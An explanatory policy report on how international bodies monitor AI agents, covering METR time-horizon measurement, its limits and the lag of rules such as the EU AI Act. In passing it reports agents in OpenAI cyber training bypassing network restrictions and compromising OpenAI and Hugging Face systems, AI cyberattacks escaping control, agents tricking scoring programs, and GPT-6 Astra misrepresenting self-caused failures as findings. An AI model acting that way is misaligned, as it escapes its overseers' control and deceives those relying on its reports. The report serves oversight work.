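# How international bodies can keep pace with AI agents

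## What AI agents are, and which international bodies watch them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by planning, using tools and acting, with limited human supervision. "Agentic AI" refers to such systems in general. A chatbot waits for the user after each answer, whereas an agent may complete a whole task before anyone checks its work. Several international bodies, most of them new, now monitor AI agents. Of these, only the European Union's AI Office can force a developer to hand over information. The people who keep these bodies informed about agents need to know what agents can do, what they do without being asked, and when the evidence calls for action, all early enough for the knowledge to be useful.

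### From model to agent

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text and other data to take in text and produce more text. A model alone cannot buy a train ticket. It becomes an agent when a developer adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Tools are other programs the model can use, such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service. Memory is a set of notes that the scaffold stores and gives back to the model when they are relevant. Permissions determine which accounts and files the tools may access, how much money they may spend, and which steps need a human's approval first.

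Suppose an official tells an agent to book and pay for a trip to a two-day meeting in Geneva for under €900. The scaffold sends the model the request, a list of the available tools and anything the memory holds about the traveller. The model writes a plan and a first instruction, such as a search for flights. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. This completes one turn of a loop of planning, acting and observing. The cheapest flight lands after the meeting opens, so on the next turn the model rejects it and searches again. Thirty turns later, the agent has compared hotels, paid by card and entered everything in the calendar, without being told which sites to visit or in what order. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of the academic literature, uses a similar errand to distinguish generative from agentic AI.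 A generative system can write the itinerary, while an agentic one also makes the booking and checks that it does not clash with the traveller's other plans.

Much of this can change without a new model or an announcement. If the agent is connected to the traveller's email, it can chase a refund, but it also reads text that strangers wrote. If its memory persists from one trip to the next, it will soon hold passport numbers. If the traveller no longer has to confirm the payment, a mistake that used to waste a minute costs €900. An operator can also let the loop run for 500 turns instead of 50, or set ten agents to work side by side.

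A body that follows agents only through model releases will miss some important changes. Test results also may not hold when an agent's scaffold or permissions change. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), describes work by its Singaporean counterpart on how to test whole systems rather than models, using realistic environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

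There is no agreed line at which a system becomes an agent. Singapore's government acknowledged this in its January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI, the only formal one that Raji and Bashir could find. The framework instead lists features that agents commonly share: some independent planning and action, over several steps, towards a goal that the user has set. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), the United Nations' expert body on the subject, gave a similar definition in its preliminary report of July 2026, describing an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. Agency comes in degrees, since even a chatbot that searches the web once before it answers has a tool and a very short loop. A record of a system's tools, permissions and supervision is therefore more useful to a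 monitor than a verdict on whether the system counts as an agent.

### What governments tested first

Government testing of advanced AI began with weapons and hacking. CBRN testing measures how much a model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers give the model problems that a weapon-maker would have to solve, or compare how far volunteers get on the same task with and without the model. Cyber testing measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems when asked, usually on practice targets. Developers and some national institutes run both kinds of test before a model is released. The institutes include UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

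Starting with these harms was sensible. States already treat them as their business, and governments hold much of the relevant knowledge, some of it classified, so official testers could contribute something a company could not easily supply itself. Testers can also check something specific, namely whether a given model can help with a given step. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration that singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Official lists have since grown longer. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission says the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address include CBRN incidents and cyber offence, as well as harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control,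 meaning a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

That last item does not fit the older tests well. CBRN and cyber tests are capability tests, which measure what a system can do when it tries, and they address the danger from someone who wants to cause harm. A propensity test measures what a system tends to do when nobody has asked for the unwanted act, and an agent that does very well on a capability test can do badly on it. For the travel agent, a capability test would check whether it can book the trip within the budget. A propensity test might make the traveller's card fail halfway through, leave the number of a colleague's card in an old email, and record whether the agent pays with that card.

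Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN Scientific Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026). The exercises were meant to develop and measure skill at breaking into computers. The problem was where the agents used that skill, which a skill score does not measure.

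### Who monitors

At the international level, monitoring (gathering and judging evidence), standard-setting (agreeing on how to test or build) and enforcement (making a developer comply) are mostly handled by separate bodies.

The UN Scientific Panel is the main monitor with a worldwide remit. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it published its first report in July 2026. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or affiliation. They write one summary report a year, add thematic briefs when they see a need, and may update the Assembly up to twice a year. They synthesise existing research, so they depend on tests that others run, and they have no power to demand information. The Assembly also limited the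 Panel to non-military matters, which excludes military agents.

The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The Panel has kept to this in its brief on the OpenAI incident, which reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers without recommending any. The UN does not review or approve the findings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points to two weaknesses in the Panel: four of its 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms, and its thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual report. The second seems to me the bigger problem for anyone following agents, who will rely most on the briefs because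 the subject moves fast and the briefs come out sooner.

The Panel also lacks the support of the United States, the country that matters most to its subject. When the Assembly voted on the 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against, Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Inquirer quoted a US representative as saying that the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, according to the UN Scientific Panel's own report. The same report says that the law requires some disclosures, but that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

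Governments discuss the Panel's annual report with companies, academics and civil society at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created in the same resolution as the Panel. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, and its co-chairs write a summary. It does not regulate or enforce. At the 2027 session in New York, the co-chairs are to seek common understandings among governments on priority areas, the closest the process comes to a negotiated outcome. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to their creation.

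The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, maintains a database of AI incidents and publishes AI Principles that governments draw on when they write their own rules. The principles are not binding, and the OECD cannot compel a developer to report anything.

### Who sets the methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works towards agreement on how to test AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British government announced the new name, and its own new role as coordinator, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), which presented the change as a renewed focus on the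 science of measurement. The work may have changed less than the name, because members had been exchanging testing methods since the Network began in November 2024. But the new name drops "safety", and sharing a method of measurement does not commit members to a view of how much risk is acceptable.

In 2026 the Network completed its first guidance on good practice, for independent evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs. UK AISI reports that members plan to give agents particular attention in further guidance. Members also run joint tests. None of this binds developers, and members bring national interests to the Network. CAISI (2026), for example, describes its part in the Network as advocating both for US interests and for rigorous measurement.

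The national institutes in the Network do much of the hands-on government testing. Each country's law determines whether its institute can demand a model or a document, and membership of the Network adds no such right. Where the law doesn't grant that right, an institute sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### Who can compel

The exception is the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, including models that other companies build into agents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists its powers in order of severity. Under Article 91, the Office can require documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the EU's scientific panel (60 experts, separate from the UN's panel) raises an alert about a systemic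 risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Office can require a provider to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies headquartered outside the EU are still subject to the Commission's powers, and the Commission can fine a company solely for refusing to answer an information request, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Nonetheless, the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue fails. The Office soon used the mildest of those powers, sending its first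 formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By early October, the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had slipped out of control, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

It is less clear how far these powers cover the behaviour of agents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those attacks. Once a model becomes part of a product, enforcement also depends on who built the product. If the company that built the model also sells the travel agent, the AI Office enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices. If a start-up built the agent on someone else's model, a national authority normally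 enforces them. The Office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the staff supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030. What the Office learns does not automatically reach other bodies, and the General Assembly's resolution does not entitle the UN Scientific Panel to see documents the Office has obtained.

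## Measure how fast agents are improving

The UN Scientific Panel has to rely on tests that others run, and METR's are among the most influential in the debate about how fast AI is progressing. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. Plotting time horizons against model release dates shows how quickly agents are improving, in units that a minister can understand.

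The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's chart to the Keeling curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped guide climate policy (recounted in Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). But carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the tasks METR chose, and during 2026 the best agents became too capable for those tasks to measure well. A body that relies on the chart therefore needs to know how METR makes it.

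### How METR works out a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. The set it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Typical tasks include writing a function or training a classifier. Each task is self-contained, so someone new to the project could do it from the instructions.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the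 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

METR's staff then turn the model into an agent by putting it in a scaffold, adjust the scaffold on a small practice set, and do six independent runs of every task in the main set. They also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, fitted to the agent's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length:

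P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log₂ t)))

Here P is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, a reflects the agent's overall ability, and b reflects how steeply its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. The chance is 50% when a equals b·log₂ t, so the 50% time horizon is h50 = 2^(a/b). At 80% the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so h80 = 2^((a − 1.39)/b).

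For a hypothetical agent with a = 2.4, b = 0.6 and t in hours, the 50% horizon is 2 to the power of 4, or 16 hours, but the 80% horizon is only about 3.2 hours. The same curve predicts success on 92% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks. Extrapolating it to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of less than five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the 99% horizon matters much more than the 50% horizon to anyone deciding whether to let an agent make payments unsupervised.

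### What the number leaves out

A 16-hour horizon means that an agent can manage tasks hard enough to take a person 16 hours, not that it can work alone for 16 hours. According to METR, agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. How long an agent runs before a person checks on it depends on whoever set up the scaffold.

A 50% horizon also describes an average across tasks of that length, so an agent may reliably succeed at some and reliably fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for overseers than random failure, because testers could study the particular tasks where failures cluster.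 But it also limits what a user gains by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would solve about 98% of tasks, whereas six attempts by GPT-5 left about a third of these tasks unsolved.

METR compares agents with people who are new to each task. An employee who already knows the code, the client and the project's history would often be much quicker. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

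### The record since 2019

When METR published its method in March 2025, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and estimated a faster doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023, with a plausible range of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, the estimate was 89 days.

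METR published its next big update on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the technology news site The Information put the new doubling time at about 3.6 months. It also reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

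| Task set | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days, which METR rounds to 7 months | about 4 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |
| November 2026 | as reported by The Information | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months cover different years and different tasks, so they do not establish that progress keeps accelerating. The November figure is also longer than the 89 days that METR had already calculated in January. Changing the tasks alone altered the result. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although the models had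 not changed. The evidence still supports a rate since 2023 well above the long-run one, with a doubling every three to four and a half months. A body that needs a single planning figure could use four months, which means eightfold growth in a year, and check whether its plans would still work with a doubling every three months.

The November update also included tasks that a program cannot mark, and the models did worse on them. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where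 models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to stay hard to establish.

The split is probably due to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success. It works best where success is quick to check, as in code and mathematics. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found the same pattern in other data. It saw faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

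### When agents outgrow the test

A test can distinguish between two models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%, so their scores don't show which is better. Researchers call this saturation, and METR's chart reached it in early 2026.

Ajeya Cotra of METR described the effect in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart. METR's task set had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because so few tasks were beyond the model, METR could tell that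 it was very capable but could not measure how capable.

In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The same month it added Claude Mythos, the last point on the old chart. The next big update came in late November, so the most widely used measure of agents' progress had no new frontier figure for more than six months. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have roughly tripled in that time.

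Longer tasks are expensive to time. If four experts each spend 40 hours on one task, METR has to pay for 160 hours of work, and some of the four may fail. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that human times in the November set are mostly estimates too, so the new set can measure stronger agents, but with less certainty.

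Testing is also slow. One evaluation usually takes METR one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. METR covers only some models, and its list of recent ones without a published horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. It advises against treating its page as a complete record of the most capable models. An international body that waits for METR to publish a model's horizon will sometimes never get one.

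Cotra's forecasts show the risk of reading too much into one result. In mid-January 2026, her central guess for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with about a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, she thought that forecast was much too cautious and raised it more than fourfold, to over 100 hours, because of the Opus 4.6 result, an imprecise measurement near the limit of the test. The horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range and well below her revised guess, though the two task sets differ, so the comparison is inexact.

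Cotra also doubts that time horizons work for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully share an hour-long bug fix, but a month's project splits fairly well, and a year's project almost always should be split. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of them, with some managing others, might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks that this probably won't work fully, because dividing a project well is itself long and difficult, but that it may work for a surprisingly large class of software. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large human team would need. If Cotra is right, the step from one week to two could matter far more, or far less, than the step from one hour to two.

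### Is the growth rate itself sound?

Two independent reanalyses of METR's data appeared in the autumn of 2026. In one, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead estimated how difficulty varies with task length from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their model was better than METR's approach at predicting results it had not been fitted to. They found that difficulty was almost flat for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

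They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason for caution about the fastest doubling times. The models at the start of those trends were in the flat stretch, where GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and its successor GPT-4o about six. Some of the steep climb since then may reflect an easy stretch of the scale.

The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact although each may rest on four attempts or an expert's guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

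The growth rate holds up because it would not change if METR's human times were all wrong by the same factor. If they were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be too, and on a logarithmic chart the whole line would move up without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler identifies one such error that the public data cannot rule out: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

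For monitoring, a 2.3-fold error in the estimated horizon is tolerable, because it amounts to a little over one doubling, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. An official can defend saying that horizons double every few months, but announcing that agents have passed 40 hours is riskier, especially if a rule or a promise depends on the number.

### From test tasks to real work

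A much larger disagreement concerns how far METR's trend applies outside its test. The writer and investor Ramez Naam compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons are about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

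Naam's comparison needs care because the long horizons in it are estimates, not METR's measurements. The estimates are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and an error in the conversion would change the ratio. Critics have also pointed out that if employees hand agents some jobs that nobody could complete, the success rate falls at every task length and the 80% horizon shrinks sharply.

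The gap is still real. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks set by employees than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set, and METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If real work lagged the test by a constant factor, the test would still show what agents could later do in real work. If the gap keeps widening, METR's doubling time is little help in predicting when agents will be able to do most office jobs. Four months of data from one company cannot settle which of these is true, and new data from developers would help most on this question.

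Computer use gives a separate reason for doubt. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer tasks and records how long a skilled person needs for each. Agents struggled with 76% of the tasks that people found hard. They also struggled with 44% of the tasks that people found easy, because they had trouble seeing what was on the screen and responding to it. Longer tasks took agents more steps, but length did not determine success as it does for software tasks. Booking trips through ordinary websites is closer to the work in this test than to the work in METR's, so the owner of an agent that does this should not assume that the length of task it can complete doubles every four months.

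In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave leading models work that its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but an editor would have rejected or revised every piece.

While running a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, despite having many examples of Epoch's house style. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models, including two newer ones that led Epoch's index. None met the employee standard.

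This test covers the work of one small organisation, which also marks the results. The average score can understate progress, because it loses one of its best results whenever Epoch retires a task that a model has mastered. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. A monitor should therefore count the retired tasks as well as follow the score.

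The two kinds of evidence conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Agents are improving very quickly at work that a program can check, and more slowly at work that needs judgement, though nobody has measured well how much more slowly. The slower progress may matter more for economic forecasts. It offers only limited reassurance about safety, because much of the work of breaking into a computer system is easy to check, such as whether a login works. An agent can therefore become dangerous at hacking long before it is good at tasks that need judgement, such as designing a chart.

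### Cost and supply

A time horizon describes what one agent can do. How much agents do in total also depends on their price and on the computing power available to run them. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a task where a program can confirm success, and each run costs €5. Each success then costs €10 on average. If the price of a run drops to €0.50, the same budget buys ten times as many successes, even though the time horizon is unchanged.

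As prices fall, agents can also take on longer projects. Cotra points out that agents are much cheaper and more patient than people, so a team of them can do far more planning, note-taking and checking than a human team would tolerate. A body that tracks only the best model's ability will miss this, and will also miss when a small criminal group can afford a skill that was once too expensive.

To track cost properly, an analyst has to hold the result constant by choosing a test and a score, then finding the cheapest model that reaches that score each quarter and recording the price of a completed task, including failed attempts. A model's advertised price is a poor substitute, because one model may use ten times as much text as another to solve the same problem. Epoch AI publishes data on AI chip sales and data centres, but these figures give only a rough idea of how many agents could run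 at once, since the same chips also train models and serve chatbots, and newer chips do more work than older ones.

### Which indicators to track

A short list of measures that someone updates on time is more useful than a long one that nobody maintains. The list should include METR's time horizon and a second measure that does not depend on METR. The Epoch Capabilities Index is suitable because it draws on many benchmarks, although its points have no everyday meaning. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A body concerned with agents should follow the software score as well as the overall one.

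The intervals below are based on how fast agents are improving. If their time horizons double about every four months, they could grow eightfold between annual checks but would usually less than double between quarterly ones. The warning signs are suggestions, and each should prompt a closer look within days.

| Indicator | How often | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% and 80% time horizons, with their ranges | Every quarter, and after each METR update | Two leading models in a row land above the range that the previous trend predicted |
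| Share of a test's longest tasks that the best agent solves at least once | With every new result | The share passes one half, so the test will soon stop separating models |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, overall and for software | Every month | A single release brings a bigger jump than any in the past year |
| Real-work tests, and internal horizons that developers publish | Every quarter | An agent meets the employee standard on open-ended work, or internal horizons start doubling as fast as METR's |
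| Cost of a completed task at a fixed standard | Every quarter | A harmful or sensitive task comes within an individual's budget |
| Computing capacity available to run agents | Every six months | Capacity grows faster than the body's last forecast allowed for |

Each entry should record when the model was released, when it was tested, and which task set and scaffold the testers used. Without those details, readers could mistake a change in the test for a change in the agents. For example, when METR re-tested GPT-5 on the new task set in January 2026, its horizon came out 55% longer. Leading models that no one has measured should also have an entry. If a model still hasn't been measured three months after its release, the body's estimate of the frontier is already most of a doubling out of date, and the body can ask a national institute in the International Network to run the test.

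## Compare that pace with the time rules take

The EU's AI Act will have taken more than seven years to get from proposal to full effect. Even at METR's slower, long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, agents' time horizons would double 12 times over that period. Guidance and expert reports come out much faster than laws, but they aren't binding. A body that monitors agents needs to know which rules will be out of date by the time they apply, and whether anything quicker can cover what those rules miss.

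### How long the rules take

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the EU published the final text on 12 July 2024. The Act's duties apply in stages, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

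The Act's most demanding rules, those for high-risk systems, do not apply yet. These systems are AI used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules by adopting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for sensitive uses were delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, when the Act takes full effect.

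One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, the detailed documents that describe how a company can meet a general legal requirement. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others are still in preparation.

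The UN moved faster, partly because it was setting up a panel rather than writing rules. The UN Scientific Panel first met in March 2026, seven months after the General Assembly created it, and published its preliminary report in July. It published its first thematic brief in September, about two months after the OpenAI incident the brief examines became public.

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began as an annual publication in January 2025. By that October, shorter updates were also coming out between editions, because AI was changing too much within months for a yearly report to keep up.

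Voluntary guidance on agents has come sooner than law. Singapore released its framework for agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deploying it, and to make specific people accountable for what it does. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, started an initiative on standards for agents, including how to secure and identify them. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how 11 official and academic texts define agentic AI, also cites guidance on using agents from the New South Wales government.

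### How much agents change in that time

The main postponement in the AI Act lasts 16 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November 2026, they grow roughly 22-fold in that time (about 4.4 doublings). If they double every seven months, they grow roughly fivefold (about 2.3 doublings). At the four-month doubling time suggested earlier for planning, they grow 16-fold (four doublings). In general, a quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in *m* months.

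| Interval | Months | Growth at a 7-month doubling time | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of the OpenAI incident to the UN Panel's brief | about 2 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models | 9 | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| UN resolution to the Panel's first report | 11 | 3 times | 8 times |
| Postponement of the AI Act's main high-risk duties | 16 | 5 times | 22 times |

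The best agents in November 2026 could finish software tasks about one working week long. By December 2027, when the postponed duties start, the same two rates would raise that length to between three and eleven working weeks.

An agent that can finish tasks 22 times as long is not 22 times as dangerous, because the harm it can do depends heavily on what it can access and who is using it. The calculation assumes that the trend holds for another year, and it is based on software tasks, where agents have improved fastest.

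Not every rule goes out of date at this rate. A duty to let a person stop the system makes as much sense for an agent that works for a week as for one that works for an hour, though it may be harder to meet. Rules go out of date much faster when they contain a number, a list or a particular test. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but as methods improve, developers need less computing to reach the same level of ability.

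### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than its rules. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book about this problem. In the introduction, Andrew Askland uses privacy law as his example. Regulators write rules for information technology as it exists at the time, the technology changes, and the wording no longer fits new practices.

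Askland also says the gap matters because judges, legislators and regulators all apply principles to facts, and they will misapply even a good principle if they misunderstand the technology. If this is right, keeping officials' knowledge of the technology current helps the law keep up, even in years when no law changes.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

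Faster lawmaking would reduce the pacing problem, but even parliaments that could legislate overnight would face the Collingridge dilemma, because they would still have to choose between acting on poor information and acting late. The AI Act shows the problem with acting early. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, and lawmakers then had to add general-purpose models, which have no single use, midway through negotiations.

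*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, building systems that tolerate error, and limiting how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. He preferred many small units to a few large ones that depend on costly, specialised infrastructure, because a society can change course more easily with small ones.

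*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, including one about timing that agents only partly fit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it in an afternoon, even after millions of people have started using it, so control can stay easy for a long time. But once a developer has released a model for download, nobody can recall all the copies. A hosted agent can also become hard to withdraw if hospitals or banks come to depend on it. A monitor should therefore record what a model can do, whether its developer can still withdraw it, and how many essential services rely on it.

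### When an agent changes but its model does not

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) goes through the AI Act article by article and concludes that the Act covers agents but fits them badly, because its rules suit products whose risks a company can assess before selling them. Agents fall under Article 3, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. But most of the Act's duties apply only to systems that count as high-risk under Article 6, and that classification depends largely on what the provider intended the system for.

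Suppose a company buys an agent to schedule meetings. A manager then connects it to the inbox for job applications and tells it to rank the candidates and invite the best five. The model is the same and nobody has written any code, but the agent is now screening applicants, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

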